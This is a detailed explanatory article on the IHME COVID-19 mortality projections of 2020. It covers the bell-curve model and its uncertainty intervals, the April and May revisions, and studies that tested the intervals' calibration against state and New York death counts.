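# Overconfident COVID-19 projections: the IHME model of 2020 and how to communicate forecast uncertainty to decision-makers

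## The projections of spring 2020 and what a 95% interval promises

In the spring of 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published projections of how many people in the United States would die in the first wave of COVID-19. It gave one figure for the country and one for each state, and revised them often. Each figure came with a 95% interval, a range meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time. Hospitals, state governments and the White House consulted the figures. Many of the intervals proved far too narrow, because deaths fell outside them much more often than 5% of the time.

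IHME published an uncertainty range with nearly every number it released. The problem was partly how the institute calculated those ranges and partly how other people read them, which is why the case still matters to anyone who makes forecasts or acts on them.

### A planning tool for hospitals

Between 23 and 27 March 2020, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services telephoned administrators at 323 hospitals, a random sample from across the country. Its report, *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), describes hospitals that lacked swabs and reagents, often waited seven days or longer for a test result, and expected to run short of ventilators. One administrator said that millions of tests were needed and only hundreds were available. Administrators wanted the government to provide, among other things, "reliable data and predictive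 models".

The shortage of tests also affected which data modellers could use. When laboratories test mainly the sickest patients, the number of confirmed cases depends on the supply of tests as well as the spread of the virus. IHME built its model on deaths, which were a steadier measure but lagged behind infections.

The institute had started in 2007 with three employees and $279 million from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and had grown to about 500 people, according to University of Washington Magazine's *COVID-19 puts UW's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in the spotlight*. One of its main projects tracks the causes of death and disability around the world. In February 2020 the institute began to project the epidemic for hospitals, including those of UW Medicine, the university's hospital system. Michelle Moratti of UW Medicine had built a planning model from the published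 literature, and in IHME's *COVID-19 modeling one year later* she describes taking its assumptions to the institute for testing. Some of them, such as how many patients a hospital would admit and how long each would stay, changed somewhat at first because there was too little data. Ryan Shackleton, who led the visualisation team, recalls in IHME's *We look back at a year of COVID-19* (2021) that his team had about a week to get the public website running. At first it showed only deaths and the demand for hospital services.

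IHME made the model public on 26 March. Its press release, *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), projected about 81,000 US deaths over the next four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. It also projected that demand for intensive care would exceed supply as early as the second week of April. Forty-one states would need more intensive-care beds than they had, and 11 might have to increase their supply by at least half. Some of the ranges were very wide. The estimated peak shortage of hospital beds of all kinds was 64,175, with a 95% interval from 7,977 to 251,059, so the upper end was more than thirty times the lower.

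These projections assumed that every state would impose strict social distancing within about a week and keep it in place. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, warned in the release that the course of the pandemic would change "dramatically for the worse" if people relaxed. The audience soon widened beyond hospital managers. On 29 March Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, pointed reporters to the IHME website. Four days later, IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model, otherwise known as "the Chris Murray Model"* (2020) still described the model as a "hospital planning tool".

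### From 81,000 to 60,000 to 134,000

Over the next six weeks the projected national death toll fell and then more than doubled. IHME's release of 5 April 2020 left the point estimate, the single central number a model reports, almost unchanged at 81,766, but gave a narrower range. Three days later, when nearly 13,000 Americans had died, the institute cut the estimate to about 60,000, according to The Business Standard's *Key US coronavirus death projection revised down to 60,000*. IHME's release of 17 April put it at 60,308 and attributed the lower figures partly to mobile-phone data showing that people in some states, especially in the South, had reduced their movements earlier than the model had assumed.

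In its release of 4 May 2020, IHME raised its projection to 134,475 deaths. People were moving about more, and IHME expected 31 states to ease their restrictions by 11 May. The institute had also changed its method, joining the March model to a second one that represents how the virus spreads. The release does not separate the two effects, so nobody can tell from it how much of the increase came from events and how much from the new model. Murray had told critics in April that a forecast is only as accurate as its data, but the May change suggests that the form of the model mattered too.

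The Seattle news site GeekWire pointed out that even the lower end of the new range, 95,092, was above the point estimate of 72,433 that IHME had issued days before. When the new range came out, more than 68,000 people had already died, which was more than IHME had projected on 17 April for the whole period to August.

The projections ran to 4 August, so they can all be checked against that day's death count. Johns Hopkins University had counted 156,668 deaths by that evening, according to AFP's *US adds 1,300 virus deaths in 24 hours* (2020).

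| Date of release | Point estimate | 95% interval | Contains 156,668? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | Yes |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | No |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | No |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | Yes |

The outcome fell just below the upper end of the first interval, which IHME calculated from the least data. Ten days later, after what Murray called "a massive infusion of new data", the institute had narrowed the interval by about 30%, and the outcome fell outside it.

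In mid-April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) argued in *Caution Warranted* that the model had "no epidemiologic basis" and gave a seductive "appearance of certainty", with intervals that left out several sources of error. Schroeder (2021), a philosopher who has published with Murray, replied in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that IHME had projected what would happen if the whole country kept to strict distancing. Because the country did not, Schroeder argued, the actual death toll cannot prove the projection wrong.

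### Two ways to project an epidemic

The charge about the missing epidemiologic basis concerns a choice of method. Most early COVID-19 projections came from SEIR models, which are named for the four groups into which they divide a population: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. A computer moves people from one group to the next, day by day. The number of new infections each day depends on how many people are infectious, how many contacts each of them has, how easily the virus passes at a contact, and how many of those contacts are still susceptible. After some days the exposed become infectious, and later the infectious recover or die. The rise and fall of the epidemic follows from these rules. The modeller can represent a school closure by lowering the number of contacts, and reopening by raising it again, which may produce a second wave in the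 model.

Curve fitting projects deaths without modelling transmission. The modeller assumes that deaths everywhere follow a curve of the same general shape, takes that shape from places whose epidemics began earlier, and stretches and shifts it until it matches the deaths so far in, say, Ohio. The rest of the curve is the projection. The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2020) compared the approach to predicting tomorrow's weather from earlier trends. IHME's model used a symmetrical bell curve for daily deaths, and in March only the Chinese city of Wuhan had gone through the whole curve.

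IHME's researchers made this choice because they distrusted transmission models so early in an outbreak, Findl and Suárez (2021) explain in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*. Such models would have had to rely on facts about other viruses where nothing was yet known about the new one, whereas the deaths in Wuhan already reflected how people and governments respond to a frightening epidemic. In PBS's *What computer based models can tell us about coronavirus*, Murray said that a modeller who ignores this response will "massively overshoot".

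Murray complained that the Imperial College London team and others were in effect assuming that people would carry on as before. That is a fair objection to a SEIR model that holds contacts constant, but less fair to SEIR models in general, since the modeller can change the contacts. The Imperial team had already published a report on 16 March on how far distancing measures could reduce deaths.

Curve fitting also involved an assumption about behaviour. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted that the method applied the death curves of foreign cities to the United States without judging whether American countermeasures would work as well as Wuhan's. A bell-shaped curve can only fall after its peak, so the March model could not represent a state that lifted its restrictions and saw deaths climb again. An interval made up of such curves excludes that possibility, however wide it is. IHME listed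 the ability to predict a resurgence among the advantages of the combined model it adopted in May.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose a forecaster predicts every evening how much rain will fall the next day. Tonight she predicts 12 millimetres and says she is 95% sure the amount will be between 4 and 25. The 12 is her point estimate, and the range from 4 to 25 is her 95% interval, which IHME calls an uncertainty interval (UI). If 30 millimetres fall, she has missed, but nobody can conclude much from that, because a forecaster who is 95% sure each day expects to miss on about one day in twenty.

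Her coverage is the share of days on which the rainfall was within her stated range. If the range contains the rainfall on about 95 of 100 days, her coverage matches the level she claimed, and her intervals are calibrated. If it misses on 30 days, her coverage is 70%. Her intervals were too narrow, so she was overconfident, even if her point estimates were good on average. Intervals can also be too wide. A forecaster who says "between 0 and 500 millimetres" every night will almost never miss, but her forecasts will not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

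Even when the intervals are accurate, the number of misses will vary by chance. If misses are independent, the number in 100 forecasts has a mean of 100 × 0.05 = 5 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or roughly 2.2. It will be between 1 and 9 about 97% of the time. Eight misses would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecaster's claim of 95% coverage, but thirty would be overwhelming evidence.

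The independence matters because one storm system that she fails to foresee may spoil five forecasts in a row, and those five misses are really one mistake. Epidemic forecasts are especially prone to this because the fifty states face the same virus at the same time, and an error in a model's assumptions about distancing will push many state projections off in the same direction. The four national intervals in the table are an extreme case, since all four are checked against the same count on the same day. Their apparent coverage of 50%, two hits out of four, is therefore very weak evidence about calibration.

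### Which intervals were too narrow?

People who say that IHME's intervals were too narrow may mean those for the national death toll, those for daily deaths in each state, or the dates on which the institute expected the wave to end. These forecasts have to be judged separately.

On 27 March, IHME projected 10,243 deaths in New York, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444. Findl and Suárez report that 31,125 people had died there by 22 June, which is above the top of that range. Yet IHME's national interval from 26 March did contain the August count. A projection that is too low in one state can be offset by one that is too high in another, and a wide national range can still contain the total when these errors don't fully cancel.

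Daily deaths are even harder to predict. A state's reported count varies from day to day partly because some offices report late and others send several days' deaths together. An interval for tomorrow's count must allow for this noise as well as the course of the epidemic. When statisticians compared IHME's early 95% intervals with the next day's deaths in each state, the reported number fell outside the interval far more often than one time in twenty.

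In March, IHME expected the wave to end between 31 May and 6 June, which it defined as fewer than ten deaths a day nationwide. In late July about 1,000 Americans were dying each day, the highest average since early June, according to *US tops 150,000 COVID deaths amid broad disease spread*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. The March interval for total deaths did not indicate this risk, and a hospital manager who took its upper end of 162,000 seriously could still have planned for a quiet summer.

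## How the model produced its curve and its intervals

IHME's March range for the death toll was wide, but its range for the end of the wave covered a single week. Both ranges came from simulations in which deaths always followed a bell-shaped curve, and a tall curve of this kind falls to near zero only slightly later than a short one.

### The equation for deaths

IHME fitted its curve to the total number of deaths to date. That total climbs slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off, so its graph looks like a stretched S. The institute's technical appendix, *Appendix B* (2020), gives the equation for the total on day t:

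D(t) = (p/2) × (1 + erf(α(t − β)))

Here erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at its midpoint. D(t) therefore rises from 0 to p. The equation has three parameters:

- p is the level at which the total finally settles.
- β is the day on which the total is rising fastest. By then it has reached exactly p/2.
- α is the speed of the epidemic. A larger α squeezes the same number of deaths into fewer days.

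IHME applied the equation to death rates adjusted for the age of each population, and fitted the logarithm of the rate. Multiplying a rate by the population gives the number of deaths.

Daily deaths are the slope of this curve. The slope of erf(x) is (2/√π) × exp(−x²), so the chain rule gives:

D′(t) = (pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²)

On day β the exponent is zero and daily deaths reach their peak of pα/√π. Acar, Er and colleagues (2021) explain in *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey* that β is the mean of a normal distribution and α is proportional to the inverse of its standard deviation. The distance from the peak, t − β, enters the equation only as a square, so the number of deaths ten days after the peak must equal the number ten days before it. The estimate of how fast deaths rose therefore also determines how fast they will fall.

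In the appendix, IHME's researchers argue that a stiff curve with few parameters can pick out the main signal in noisy data, and that curves of this kind "impose rigid assumptions that make forecasting more stable". When a state has recorded only a few dozen deaths, a flexible curve may swing wildly with each new report, while a rigid curve stays steady even if its shape is wrong.

### From closure orders to a peak date

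In late March, most states had data for only the beginning of the S-shaped curve. Many combinations of p, α and β fit these early data about equally well, so IHME also used the dates of government social distancing orders to place the peak.

For each state, IHME counted the days from when the death rate passed 0.31 per million (about three deaths in a state of ten million) until the authorities had imposed enough of four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and severely restricting travel. A day with one measure counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. Suppose a state had no measures for six days, one measure for the next three days, two measures for six more days, and three measures from then on. Its count would be 6 + (3 × 0.67) + (6 × 0.334), or about 10 days of unchecked growth.

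IHME combined this count with how long deaths had kept accelerating in Wuhan after its lockdown, and rescaled the result so that Wuhan had the value 1. This was the model's covariate (explanatory variable). IHME multiplied the covariate by a number estimated from places past their peak, which in March meant Wuhan alone, to get the time from the threshold to the peak. A state with a covariate of 1.2 would therefore take 20% longer than Wuhan to reach its peak. In March IHME also ran a variant in which the covariate determined the final death rate p, and combined the two sets of results.

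The phrase "uniform compliance" covers several assumptions in this procedure, any of which could fail while the others held. One was that states would adopt the missing measures within seven days of each forecast, which IHME extended to 21 days on 17 April. A state with a single measure in March could therefore add no more than 7 × 0.67 = 4.7 days to its count, however long its governor waited.

IHME also assumed that the measures would work as they had in Wuhan. Any three of the four reduced the count to zero, which treated closing schools and shops and telling people to stay at home in Ohio as equivalent to sealing off a Chinese city. IHME reported on 5 April, in an update that appears in Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*, that only Alaska had restricted travel severely enough to meet its criteria. IHME had acknowledged in March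 that a state might need all four measures to follow Wuhan's path.

The model also assumed that the restrictions would stay in place. Its covariate included only the days before they took effect, so the model had no term for the day a governor lifted them.

Finally, the model used the dates of the orders as a proxy for what people did. The covariate was the same whether residents stayed at home a week before their governor's order or ignored it when it came. IHME's own paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), acknowledges that phone data from some places showed people changing their behaviour before any mandate. The model could account for some of these differences because IHME let each state's peak move earlier or later to match the deaths already recorded there. But it had no parameter for compliance that could vary between simulated futures, so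 none of them included Americans growing tired of staying at home.

### What the March interval included

To calculate its first intervals, IHME separated uncertainty about fixed effects from uncertainty about random effects. Fixed effects are averages across all locations, such as the typical speed of an epidemic. Random effects are the amounts by which each location departs from those averages. IHME estimated the uncertainty of both from the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as a parameter moves away from its best value. If a small change in the peak date makes the fit much worse, for example, the data determine that date well and its range is narrow.

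For a state with few deaths, IHME relied mainly on the variation among other places. As reports came in, the state's own data counted for more and the range of likely parameter values narrowed. For example, if peak dates elsewhere have a standard deviation of 10 days, and the state's own data alone would give a standard deviation of 5, combining the two gives a variance of 1/(1/100 + 1/25) = 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 days. IHME drew many sets of parameters at random from these ranges, calculated a curve for each set, and added up the deaths. The middle 95% of the totals formed the interval.

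This procedure captures parameter uncertainty, or uncertainty about the numbers inside a model whose form the modeller takes as given. It leaves out structural uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether the form and assumptions are right. Every randomly drawn curve was bell-shaped and was based on the assumption that the missing measures would be introduced on time and stay in place.

While the model was in daily use, the statistician Lucy D'Agostino McGowan (2020), in *IHME Model Uncertainty*, listed six sources of uncertainty: the choice of curve, the distributional assumptions, the estimation of the parameters, systematic errors in the states' death counts, random errors in those counts, and the data from places that seemed to have peaked. She judged that the March bands covered only the estimation of the parameters. She did not think this unusual or bad, and she suspected that a forecaster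 who quantified all six might have basically no answer to give. That is fair to the modellers, and a statistician who knows what is missing can allow for it. But a reader who sees only a "95%" interval for the number of people who will die cannot tell which sources of error it leaves out.

The March method also miscalculated the one part of the uncertainty that it did cover. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) explains that the calculation is valid only if the errors on successive days are independent. IHME fitted its curve to running totals, and Tuesday's total includes every death in Monday's. If Monday's total lies above the curve, Tuesday's probably will too, and the formula counts the same error as new evidence each day. Acar and colleagues also attribute IHME's understated uncertainty to this problem.

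A simpler calculation shows how much correlation between measurements can matter. The average of 20 independent measurements has a standard error of 0.22σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.72σ. An analyst who overlooked the correlation would report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be, even if the equation for the curve were correct.

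### Why the end date hardly moved

The March projection can be roughly reconstructed with a single national curve. IHME projected 81,114 deaths in total and about 2,300 a day at the peak, which fell on 15 April according to Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020). Since the peak equals pα/√π, these figures determine α:

α = 2,300 × √π / 81,114 ≈ 0.050

If deaths fall to 10 a day, IHME's mark for the end of the wave, s days after the peak, then 10 = 2,300 × exp(−α²s²), and therefore:

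s = √(ln 230) / α ≈ 2.33 / 0.050 ≈ 46 days

Forty-six days after 15 April is 31 May, the first day of IHME's published one-week window.

If the deaths double and α stays the same, the total becomes 162,228, almost exactly the upper end of the March interval, and the peak becomes 4,600 a day. Deaths then take √(ln 460)/α, or about 49 days, to fall from the peak to below 10 a day, so the wave ends only three days later, still inside the window. Ten times the original number of deaths would delay the end by only nine days.

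The delay is short because a bell curve falls by a larger percentage each day after its peak. With this α, ten days after the peak, daily deaths are falling by about 5% a day. The rate is 14% at thirty days and 21% at forty-six. Near the end, daily deaths can halve in about three days.

A smaller α would have made more difference. If it were half as large and the total stayed the same, deaths would fall below 10 a day on about 11 July. The March method could in principle represent this parameter uncertainty. Changing the form of the curve has a similar effect, but the method could not represent that uncertainty. *Appendix B* describes another S-shaped curve, the logistic, which IHME tried and rejected because it fitted the available data less well. Those data came mostly from epidemics that were still rising. A logistic curve with the same total and the same peak would take about 60 days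 to fall below 10 deaths a day, which moves the end to 14 June. Replacing one plausible S-shaped curve with another therefore moves the date more than four times as far as doubling the number of deaths.

IHME fitted a separate curve for each state and added them up, so a single national curve is a simplification. Because the states peaked at different times, the sum was broader than any single state's curve, and the last states to peak largely determined the national end date. The calculation therefore helps explain the published window but does not reproduce it. Projections for individual states also fell steeply. UT Austin's *New Model Forecasts When States Likely to See Peak in COVID-19* reports that, for 30 April, IHME projected 2 deaths in Illinois and 35 in Pennsylvania, while the university's rival model projected 75 and 134.

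### Objections to the model

In a critique published in a medical journal on 14 April, Jewell and colleagues questioned how far anyone could extrapolate from so few completed epidemics. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early. Places that bring deaths down first may be a poor guide to places where control is harder. Jewell and colleagues did not dispute that hospitals might run out of beds or that stay-at-home orders should remain.

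Critics compared the method to Farr's law, the idea that epidemics follow a normal curve, which a modeller can shift and stretch to fit the data. Many such curves can fit the early weeks but give very different totals and end dates. The critics also doubted IHME's assumption that distancing has the same effect everywhere. The comparison with Farr's law is a little harsh because IHME's random effects allow for some local differences, but those effects cannot add a second wave to the curve.

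The death counts were also uncertain. In Bergamo, in northern Italy, excess deaths were several times the official COVID-19 count. An undercount makes only the curve's height wrong if officials miss the same share of deaths throughout an epidemic, but it also distorts the shape if they catch up on late reports as the weeks pass. IHME was using the shape of the early curve to predict the rest.

Jewell and colleagues called the model's ranges broad but still thought them too narrow. They warned that people were reading the upper end as the worst case, when it described at best one scenario. The model implied that fewer than 5% of people would catch the virus, and if more did, deaths could exceed the upper end. The ranges were also unstable. As its forecast for New York worsened between 27 and 30 March, IHME became more confident that the worst outcomes would not happen. It raised its point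 estimate for the state from 10,243 to 15,546 deaths but lowered the upper end of the range from 26,444 to 22,255.

### The April revisions

IHME had begun to change the model before the critique came out. On 5 April, it added seven places where deaths seemed to have peaked, five in Italy and two in Spain, so that its estimate of the time to the peak no longer depended on Wuhan alone. Deaths in those places had peaked sooner after distancing began than in Wuhan, so IHME projected earlier peaks for several American states. The added data did not necessarily remove the bias, because only epidemics that had peaked quickly could be past their peak by early April.

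The institute also stopped relying on a single weighting of the four measures. It ran the model with three sets of weights: the original set, one that counted a day with one measure as 0.86 of a day and a day with two as 0.57, and one that counted both as full days. The state in the earlier example would have a count of 10, 12 or 15 days, depending on the weights. IHME pooled the results equally, so the forecast's uncertainty now included the arbitrary choice of weights. According to Manchester Ink Link, IHME dropped the variant in which distancing determined the final death rate because it had predicted poorly.

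The most important change to the intervals was that IHME began to set their width from the spread of the model's measured errors. To measure these errors, it hid the later part of each location's data, fitted the model to the earlier part, and compared the projection with the hidden deaths. It repeated this for every possible cut-off, then pooled the errors across locations by how many days of data the model had used and how many days ahead it was predicting. Because these errors included any caused by a badly shaped curve, the new intervals accounted for those too.

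*Appendix B* gives an example of the size of the errors. With 10 days of data and a forecast 10 days ahead, the standard deviation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. That implies a 95% interval from about one-fifth to five times the projected daily death rate. With 20 days of data, the standard deviation fell to 0.54, which narrows the interval to a factor of about 2.9 in each direction.

When IHME simulated a future, it applied one random error, scaled to the forecast horizon, to the whole curve. Deaths in that future were either too high or too low throughout, so the errors added up in the total. This was better than treating each day's error as independent.

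The new method still had three weaknesses. First, IHME used the spread of past errors and ignored their average, so large errors in the same direction could produce a narrow interval in the wrong place. For example, if a model had been too low in every test, with errors of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6 on the logarithmic scale, the spread would be only about 0.1. That would give an interval of roughly 20% around the projection, even though actual deaths had been about 65% higher than projected.

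Long-range forecasts were also a problem because nobody could yet check them. In the example, a state with 20 days of data has measured errors only for forecasts up to 14 days ahead. IHME used the last of these values for all later dates, treating a forecast for July as no more uncertain than one for the end of the month.

The errors also multiplied the projected number of deaths, so the interval shrank toward zero as the bell curve did. At 14 days ahead, the interval for that state would reach about 3.3 times the projection. For IHME's projection of 2 deaths in Illinois, a factor of 3.3 gives only about 7, far below the 75 in the Texas model.

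On 17 April, IHME added data on people's movements from Google and from two companies that analyse phone locations, Descartes Labs and SafeGraph. It used the data to estimate how much each type of order reduced movement, and weighted the orders accordingly. Because the weights differed by source (closing schools received 0.37 with Google's data and 0.20 with SafeGraph's), IHME ran the model with each source and pooled the results. The covariate was still a weighted count of days without each order, so two states that issued the same orders on the same dates received the same value, even if people in one of them were out far more than in the other.

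IHME also made the bell curve's shape more flexible. For states with at least 18 days of data, it added together 13 copies of the fitted curve, with peaks two days apart, and chose a weight between 0 and 1 for each copy. The sum could be lopsided or have a flat top. This was necessary because IHME's researchers had found that the single long-term curve underestimated deaths in New York and could not adjust to the length of the peak. But the last copy peaked only 12 days after the original and fell just as steeply. In the national example, giving all 13 copies full weight would make total deaths 13 times as high, yet daily deaths would still fall below 10 about 62 days after the original peak, 16 days later than with one bell.

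Some of the April intervals were very narrow. In *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME estimated that European hospitals had needed 120,080 beds for COVID-19 patients at the peak on 6 April, with a 95% interval from 119,183 to 121,107, less than 1% in either direction. The peak had already passed, so IHME could use recorded deaths up to that day. It calculated the number of beds from deaths rather than counting them, using estimates of how many patients hospitals admit for each death and how long they stay. Such estimates are imprecise. On 5 April, IHME had put the American ratio at 7.1 admissions per death, with an interval from 4.0 to 12.7. Uncertainty that large would have made the bed interval many times wider.

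In the European paper, IHME estimated the peak shortage of beds, beyond usual capacity, at 28,270, with an interval from 0 to 126,788. The upper end of this interval is higher than the upper end of the interval for all the beds patients needed. Hospitals cannot be short of more beds than their patients need, so the two intervals cannot describe the same day.

### The hybrid model of May

By late April, the data did not fit the shape of the curve. GeekWire reported that IHME attributed an increase in its projection to flatter and longer peaks in many states and to deaths "not falling very quickly after the peak". The projection's interval then ran from 56,563 to 130,666 deaths. Adjusting p could raise the whole curve, but the error was in the curve's decline after the peak.

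In the hybrid of 4 May, IHME first estimated the course of deaths and then fitted an SEIR model to the result. The simplest equation of this family, which Sudhakar and colleagues set out for a model without the exposed group, shows what changed. If S is the share of people who are susceptible, I the share who are infectious, b the rate of transmission and g the rate of recovery, the number of infectious people changes at the rate:

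dI/dt = bSI − gI

Infections grow when bS is greater than g and shrink when it is smaller. Reopening raises b, so the hybrid could produce a second rise, which the March equation had ruled out. Whether it did depended on the assumptions about contacts, which IHME could vary and others could dispute. IHME now estimated those contacts and their effects from movement, population density, testing and temperature.

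The hybrid kept a weaker form of one old assumption. IHME accounted for states easing their restrictions, but it assumed that the mandates still in force would stay until infections were minimal. The hybrid's intervals could also still narrow quickly. On 4 May, IHME projected 4,913 deaths in Georgia by August, with a range of 2,013 to 12,125. Its next US update that month, *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up*, lowered the projection to 3,596 and the upper end of the range to 7,078.

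At the end of May, IHME kept the SEIR model but replaced the preset bell curve it had used for two months with splines, which are flexible curves made of short joined pieces. Sudhakar and colleagues report that, in a later comparison of seven models, the version with splines predicted most accurately.

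## Testing the intervals against the deaths that followed

IHME kept dated copies of its projections online, so other researchers could compare each interval with the deaths that states later reported. Deaths in individual states fell outside the March intervals for the next day far more often than they should have, but the national total fell within its March interval.

### The next day's deaths, state by state

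Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, counted how often the deaths a state reported on a given day fell inside the 95% interval that IHME had forecast the day before, without considering the model's equations or assumptions. The reported deaths came from Johns Hopkins University. IHME published next-day forecasts for 11 days between 30 March and 2 May, covering the fifty states and Washington, D.C. If the intervals were calibrated, reported deaths would fall inside them in about 48 of the 51 places on a typical day, and the misses would be about equally split between above and below.

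| Date of deaths | Inside the interval | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 8 April | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| 13 April | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 April | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

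On the first four days, the death counts in 51% to 76% of states fell outside intervals that should have missed 5% of the time. (The paper's discussion section gives 49% to 73%, which does not match its table.) The intervals became less reliable as the day approached, although forecasts usually improve. For 1 April, the intervals made three days ahead contained 43% of the state counts, those made two days ahead 37%, and those made the day before 24%. IHME's intervals were evidently narrowing faster than its forecasts were improving. On 31 March, in the 25 places where deaths exceeded the upper limit, the error of the two-day forecast explained 96% of the variation in the error of the one-day forecast, so an extra day of data had hardly corrected the errors.

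In early April IHME began to set the width of its intervals from the model's past errors, and next-day coverage rose to between 74% and 100%. The new next-day intervals for 4 April contained 74% of the state death counts, while the March model's intervals for the same day, made three and four days ahead, contained 41% and 39%. Marchant and colleagues calculated that with this many states, coverage below 88% is unlikely to be due to chance, so the intervals for 4, 8 and 13 April were still too narrow or in the wrong place. On those days, most of the states outside their intervals reported fewer deaths than the lower limit.

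Coverage can rise because the forecasts get better or because the intervals get wider. To see which had happened, Marchant and colleagues divided the width of each state's interval on its projected peak day by the deaths projected for that day. This relative width grew sharply in April. The point estimates did not get more accurate, and on 4 and 13 April they were somewhat worse than before. The researchers doubted that intervals this wide could guide policy.

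The hybrid model of May described an epidemic better than the old model, but its short-range intervals were much worse calibrated. The paper dates the hybrid to 2 May, two days before IHME announced it. Its intervals contained 45% of state counts one day ahead, 33% two days ahead, 23% three days ahead and 55% four days ahead. Most of the counts outside the intervals were again too low, and for 4 May 71% of states reported fewer deaths than the lower limit. The old model's four-day-ahead intervals for 2 May contained 88% of the counts.

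### How much of this was noise?

A defender of IHME could object that daily death counts are a poor test of the intervals. States tend to report few deaths over a weekend and catch up early in the week. On Monday 30 March, reported deaths were below the interval in 47% of states, and the next day they were above it in 51%. The epidemic did not change that much overnight, so late reports probably account for much of the swing.

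In small states, chance alone can push a day's deaths outside the interval. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a state averages 4 deaths a day and gives an interval of 3 to 5 for that average. If deaths occur independently, the number on any one day follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that it is 3, 4 or 5 is 0.195 + 0.195 + 0.156, or about 55%. The count would fall outside the interval on about 45% of days even though the model had the average right. IHME's March intervals were vulnerable to this problem because they accounted for uncertainty about the curve but not for random variation in daily counts around it.

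Part of the shortfall therefore comes from testing an interval for an average as if it were an interval for a count. But IHME gave its readers no reason to think the interval was for anything other than a count. The charts GeekWire reproduced on launch day plotted actual daily deaths and the shaded 95% band together. Noise also cannot explain the drop in coverage in May, because the old model's 88% and the hybrid's 45% for 2 May come from the same death reports and only the intervals differed.

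Correlated errors are a more serious obstacle to attaching a probability to these results. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that the usual test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that depend on one another across places. The 88% cut-off that Marchant and colleagues used is too strict because it assumes that errors in different states are independent.

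The March result holds even if the states are strongly correlated. Intervals with a true miss rate of 5% must still miss 5% of the time on average, so half or more of the states can miss on at most one day in ten. Anything more frequent would push the average above 5%. Half or more of the states missed on all four days tested. This alone is not conclusive, because four neighbouring days could share one bad stretch. But a shared error would push most states the same way, and on 1 April, 37% of states were below their intervals and 39% were above, so the intervals were too narrow.

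### Four models of New York

The same five researchers and two others next studied New York, where more people had died than in any other state. Their paper, *A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020), compared IHME's forecasts of daily deaths there with those of three other models, from Youyang Gu, the University of Texas at Austin (UT) and Los Alamos National Laboratory. It covered forecasts one to fourteen days ahead, between 25 March and 5 June, and tested each model against the death counts its makers had used to fit it. The earlier study may have been unfair to IHME in this respect, because it used Johns Hopkins data although, according to Chin and colleagues, IHME fitted its model to counts from the *New York Times*.

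| Model | First forecast | Daily deaths outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | 25 March | 45.7% for forecasts made in March; 26.0% from 3 April to 3 May; 47.4% from 4 May |
| Youyang Gu | 2 April | 31.1% over the whole period |
| UT Austin | 14 April | 14.6% one day ahead; 67.5% fourteen days ahead |
| Los Alamos | 16 April | 40.0% one day ahead; 9.1% fourteen days ahead |

The intervals of all four models, including IHME's, missed far more often than 5% of the time, and only about one forecast in ten came within 10% of the reported deaths. IHME's intervals again went from narrow to wide and back. In April they ran from roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day, yet they still missed 26% of the time.

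The Texas model's intervals were nearly adequate for the next day but very poor two weeks ahead, whereas the Los Alamos intervals improved from poor to nearly right over the same range. Los Alamos came closest to 95% coverage overall, but its first forecast appeared on 16 April, too late for the state's main decisions. Buckee and Johansson (2020) noted in their commentary on the study, *Individual model forecasts can be misleading, but together they are useful*, that the four models had failed despite their different approaches. Curve fitting alone therefore cannot explain the failures.

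The New York figures include some reporting errors. Chin and colleagues examined five public sources of daily deaths for the state and found large disagreements. One of the Johns Hopkins series shows a negative number of deaths for 19 April because earlier reports were corrected. The *New York Times* began to include probable deaths on 7 May, which produced a spike in the data behind IHME's model. One such day can count as a miss up to fourteen times, once for each forecast horizon, so the 47.4% for May may overstate the model's own failure. The researchers didn't smooth the counts because the choice of method could affect the conclusions. That decision is reasonable, but it means the percentages combine model errors with reporting errors.

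The test of intensive-care beds avoids the problem with death reports and concerns the purpose for which IHME built the model. New York's actual intensive-care use on 1 April fell outside the interval of every forecast IHME made for that date between 25 and 31 March, although the intervals were about 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. Actual use was well below the projections. From the third week of April, the projections were too low. Late that month, the model projected that no COVID-19 patients would need intensive care by the middle of May, but many still did.

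### Width and misses in a single score

Marchant and colleagues criticised the March intervals as too narrow and the April ones as too wide. Both criticisms may be fair, but a forecaster needs to know how much extra width is acceptable for a given gain in coverage.
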